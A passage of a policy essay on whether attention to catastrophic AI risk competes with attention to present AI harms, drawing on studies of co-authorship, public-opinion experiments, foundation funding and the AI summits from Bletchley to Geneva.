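On the summit's first day, Tegmark said the debate between the camps was "starting to melt away", according to Bloomberg. He said people worried about existential risk had realised that "they have to support those who are warning about immediate harms" and win them as allies in getting safety standards adopted. There was some evidence for this, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience signed the civil society communique alongside the AI Now Institute that same day.

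Tegmark was generous in asking his own side to make the first move, but he justified it as a useful strategy. A campaigner against biased lending software might reasonably wonder how long its support would last once the standards were in place.

Bengio made the political argument more fully in 2024. He wrote that both groups want governments to protect the public through regulation and public oversight, and that the people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead. The technology lobby had already blocked or watered down laws in many countries, he argued, so everyone who wanted rules with real force should unite. He said "infighting" greatly reduced their chances of getting any.

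The weakness of this argument is that the industry is not always an opponent. According to Encode AI, an advocacy group, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported an Illinois law that makes the state the first to require third-party audits of AI systems. Independent audits were one of Brauner and Chan's remedies. From 1 January 2027, the law will also require large AI companies to publish their safety practices and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the law is aimed at large AI companies, so it probably wouldn't help a patient whose hospital used a bad proxy.

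Company support of this kind makes critics of the safety camp suspicious. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) noted in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that talk of existential risk flatters technology companies' products, helps them recruit, and lets them appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on less dramatic systems. Well-intentioned academics and charities can therefore end up promoting corporate interests. Some on the ethics side want the safety camp to acknowledge this, whether or not the risk is real.

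That seems a fair request, and Bengio's argument would be stronger if he had met it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement alongside him. Critics who blame those companies for the harm were bound to ask whether the signatories sided with the industry. Brauner and Chan pointed out in response that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry, but this answers a charge about motives, not one about effects.

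### Where the agreement runs out

Bristow and colleagues thought the idea of two opposed camps was mostly a caricature. They found much common ground, including worries about competitive pressure and weak accountability, support for many of the same policies, and a fear that mistakes built into the technology now will be hard to undo. They also described differences that a more civil debate would not resolve.

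The biggest disagreement between the camps is over how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety camp generally expects that, if the technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually be able to build agents that people can't control. The ethics camp considers the chance of this negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Much else follows from that estimate, including how urgent the problem is, how much money it deserves and how strict the rules should be. People can agree entirely about what causes AI to go wrong and still disagree about whether to spend anything on preventing extinction.

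The two camps may also weigh the same facts differently. Bristow and colleagues associated the safety camp with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and the ethics camp with giving priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. The camps also interpret competition differently. Ethics researchers tend to hold developers responsible for what they build, which leads them to want companies held to account. Safety researchers are more inclined to see developers as caught in a race that no single company can leave, so they may think an international agreement matters more.

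Critics writing on fast.ai accepted the common causes but rejected the priority given to extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* they allowed that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely. But they argued that any harm a rogue AI could do was far more likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" using AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously, and that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. Brauner and Chan had no real answer to this in their article, beyond saying that 20 years is a short time to build global institutions. The choice of priority still matters, because an auditor with a fixed number of days has to choose between testing a model for bias and testing it for dangerous skills.

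Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety seemed to want to avoid ranking the risks. He wrote on Twitter that the extinction statement covered both near-term and long-term risks, as TIME reported, and that there were "many important and urgent risks from AI". But the one-sentence statement had called for a global priority, which readers could reasonably take as a ranking.

Remedies conflict most clearly over open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it. Bengio thought in 2024 that publishing weights might still do more good than harm, since it let academics study safety. For more capable models, he wanted democratic governments, not chief executives, to decide whether to publish the weights. He argued that an open model is easier to attack and that its developer can't repair it after release. He answered the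 argument that open weights give more people access by saying that the rising cost of computing would probably leave only a few organisations able to train the most advanced models, which would give them immense power. He proposed putting outside interests on their boards and giving trustworthy researchers controlled access to the code.

People who worry mainly about who controls AI may want wider access to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, quote one paper arguing that open weights are probably essential to protect users from a company's change of strategy. Another warns that access to AI may be "colonial" if it costs too much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a central disagreement over how much centralised control of AI is justified. A licensing system like the one the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice proposed would require settling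 that disagreement.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other inside a model. One paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed reports that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased language models against marginalised groups. Another proves that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Cooperation can still be worthwhile, but engineers can't assume that a fix for one problem will help with another.

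### How far the two fields cooperate

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much the two fields work together by examining who wrote papers with whom at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

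Roytburg and Miller's further conclusion, that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, is less convincing. The best-connected 5% of researchers lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the effect comes from some researchers having a great many co-authors. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Keywords are a crude test, but this suggests that the two camps are not isolated from each other.

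Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and had a language model score how much each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They put 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to bridge the fields, while 32 rejected the other field's framing outright, 26 of them from the ethics side. The counts are approximate because, when the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first.

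They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, which seems too strong. A low score shows only that a paper hardly discusses the other field, and a paper on filtering noise from training data has little reason to. The figure of 32 is more surprising, because Bengio complained of infighting, yet fewer than 1% of these papers attack the other side. There may be far more infighting on social media, which the study did not cover.

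The study also gives a rough test of Brauner and Chan's two root causes. It found little joint work on the technical one. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers were more likely to discuss whose values a system should follow. There was much more agreement about competition. About one in seven of the papers that engaged with the other field, including hostile ones, discussed the race between developers, and these largely agreed that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagreed mainly about whether companies and governments could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

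## Does attention to catastrophe come at the expense of present harms?

The distraction objection holds that attention to AI's harms is zero-sum, so whatever catastrophic risk gains, people already harmed by AI lose. This is a more serious problem than safety and ethics researchers ignoring each other's papers, which they can do without much harm to each other. Bletchley's critics worried about competition for public concern, money, regulation and time on a summit's agenda. Only agenda time is zero-sum by simple arithmetic, because an hour on bioweapons at a two-day meeting leaves an hour less for everything else. A voter can start worrying about two dangers at once, and a legislature can address both in the same bill.

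### Climate change and child labour

By 2024 people had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risk, saying it would "suck all the air out of the room". Bengio replied that a democracy has many discussions at once. He wrote that people don't usually tell climate campaigners to keep quiet so that exploited children get more attention, or to stop discussing the long-term effects of climate change because communities need to adapt now. He would understand the request if somebody had a strong argument that an AI catastrophe was impossible. He also thought threats to democracy and human rights deserved much more attention than they were getting.

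The comparison with child labour is the weaker half of this reply, because different ministries and campaigners deal with child labour and the climate, whereas the same few officials were handling AI bias and AI bioweapons. Adaptation to climate change is a closer match, but it competes with cutting emissions for money, since a government can't spend the same million on a wind farm and a sea wall. People who work on local environmental problems sometimes complain that climate change absorbs all the attention.

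*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made the best counter-argument. Three of its four authors hold posts at Mila, Bengio's own institute, and the fourth is a vice president at Google. The paper pointed out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Calling extinction a "global priority", as the Center for AI Safety's statement had, therefore means giving other problems lower priority. The paper compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which governments spend little because they consider it improbable and have more pressing problems.

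They did not want research on existential risk to stop, and they conceded that talk of rogue superintelligence might at least draw policymakers' attention to AI safety. Attention is finite, but attention to catastrophe doesn't necessarily come at the expense of AI's present harms. A minister who spends a day on AI catastrophe might otherwise have spent it on pensions, and might become more interested in facial recognition as a result. The asteroid comparison also works only if an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely as they believed, which Bengio disputed.

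### What frightening headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the UK and the rest in the United States. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risk, one only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines and opening lines came from real news items, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

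Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Those in the second rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and those in the third answered all of these questions.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once (they had registered 69 in advance). Participants generally thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

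One result supports the critics: in the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated that impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. So the experiments found no consistent distraction, but they don't rule out a small one.

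They also couldn't show much about legislators or funders. Participants read a handful of headlines, not months of news coverage, and they could rate both bias and extinction as serious without making the trade-offs a foundation faces in dividing its budget. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, went further and took the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the evidence. It counts the finding against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected.

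A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. It tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them act, for example by signing a petition. Fifteen times, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of the six themes. Respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it higher than most did, but still only fourth. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording could affect the results a good deal. For example, one odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

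Trippenbach and colleagues were worried about extinction, but wanted to build support for regulation by talking about jobs and children instead. They found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Bletchley, so it is hard to argue that extinction took much of the public's attention away from present harms. But they also said that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to issues the public ranks low, which helps the critics. The attention that mattered most in 2023 was probably that of a few hundred officials, advisers and funders, and neither survey measured it.

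### Money and laws

In late 2023 a writer who worked in AI governance, and who admitted to being closer to the safety camp, looked for evidence beyond opinion surveys, including data on Google searches since January 2022. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and those for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. The effect on the other ten topics was indistinguishable from zero.

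These estimates are weak, as the writer conceded. They control for general interest in AI, but assume that nothing else drives both kinds of search. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and copyright, for example, would violate that assumption. The same method implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, who works on that risk.

The funding figures are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million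 for work on current harms, but did not say over what period.

Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. The groups might also have received even more without it, since funding for all kinds of AI work was growing. Still, funding for present harms did not disappear in 2023. The figures exclude public money, such as Britain's spending on tests of frontier models. Some public money for safety did go to wider problems. In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the government's testing team, announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns how society copes with AI.

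On regulation, the writer's main evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, the day the unions and their allies published their letter to Sunak. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she praised the order as comprehensive. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights since June, though few bills become law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both bias and frontier models.

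The writer made an exception for Bletchley, conceding that the balance of the risk sessions was some evidence that other concerns had lost out. The writer accepted the organisers' division of labour and gave that evidence less weight than the executive order. But the concession matters because the critics were objecting to this summit in particular.

### The summits after Bletchley

If the focus on catastrophe was keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention when that focus weakened. It had weakened by the next summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Governments there put innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. Just before the summit opened, 25 scientists, including Bengio, published a paper in *Science* calling for stronger action on AI's risks. The University of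 Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reported their view that progress since Bletchley had been insufficient.

France dropped "safety" from the title when it held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit abandoned the caution of the earlier meetings and, in RUSI's words, "pivoted to boosterism". Bengio said afterwards that it had missed an opportunity to take the risks more seriously.

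India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that 89 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration, which covered skills, access to AI and energy efficiency as well as trustworthiness. That was about three times as many countries as at Bletchley. Access is a pressing issue for a government whose citizens can't afford the technology, and Bletchley had hardly touched it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a shift from safety towards spreading AI, adopting it and using it for development.

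The victims of present harms don't seem to have gained much from this. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International complained that the Delhi summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and companies. Amnesty's examples were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare. The first two had also been in the letter to Sunak, which Amnesty had signed. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argued that sessions on solidarity and social impact had never been central to the summits, and now seemed to "have been fully sidelined".

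Growth and investment replaced catastrophic risk as the focus. This counts against the idea that worry about catastrophe was the main obstacle to action on present harms. The comparison is imperfect, because the hosts were different and the American government had turned against regulation in the meantime. The earlier focus on safety may also have done damage that a change of subject couldn't repair, though nobody has shown that it did.

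### From safety to security

The clearest case of a government dropping a present harm from its AI safety work happened in Britain. When Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crime.

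This looks like the trade-off critics had warned about in an organisation with limited staff, but the crimes the government named included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The institute kept security harms, both present and future, and dropped bias, the harm that mattered most to critics concerned about lending and policing. The politics of early 2025 made that choice easier to defend, because bias had become an awkward subject to raise with Washington, and fear of catastrophe may have helped too.

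The International AI Safety Report, Bletchley's other lasting product, has a broader scope. In 2024 Bengio said it covered current human rights issues, privacy, democracy and copyright, as well as the concentration of power and dangerous misuse. At a panel on the 2026 edition in Delhi, its senior adviser Alondra Nelson spoke about manipulation, anxiety over jobs and damage to social cohesion, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Josephine Teo, who had chaired the session on loss of control at Bletchley, told the same audience about a new Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone reports them. It is easier to add topics to a long report than to a summit, but Teo's example suggests that a minister who worries about loss of control can also act on present harms.

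### The same complaint in reverse

As the summits changed, safety advocates began to raise their own objection about distraction. In Seoul, Tegmark accused the big technology companies of shifting attention away from existential risk to delay regulation, and compared them to the tobacco industry. He added that policymakers could and should deal with both ongoing harms and escalating risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of using the threat of extinction to shift attention away from current harm. The accusations could both be partly right, because the industry is large, but neither shows that attention actually shifted.

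Before the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024) urged France to preserve the summit series' "niche" as the place where all major governments, including China's, discuss AI safety. It wanted the scientific part of the meeting to build a common understanding of global risks, "chiefly loss of control risk". A year earlier, it had proposed that Bletchley give a whole session to existing harms such as Robodebt. The institute seems to have become more protective of the time for catastrophic risk as that time became scarcer, as one would expect if the agenda is zero-sum.

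Bengio has come close to saying so. He co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026), a July briefing that calls for changes so that wider public engagement does not "come at the expense of" work on frontier AI. Critics in 2023 expressed the reverse worry in almost the same words.

The complaint about Delhi is hard to reconcile with any claim that catastrophic risks and present harms don't compete for attention. If a broad programme can squeeze out frontier safety there, a narrow one could squeeze out wrongful dismissals and biased policing at Bletchley. Bengio's 2024 reply still holds, because it was about public debate, where Hoes and Gilardi's results mostly support him. But it doesn't address how a summit divides its two days. On that point, the defenders have to argue instead that other forums were better suited to present harms.

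That argument may have become a little stronger. In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) noted. Velasco and colleagues also proposed two tracks of participation at future summits, with separate technical meetings, so that the subjects would compete less for time.

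Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second could cover a session on loss of control or one on automated welfare decisions, and the organisers will again have two days to divide between topics.
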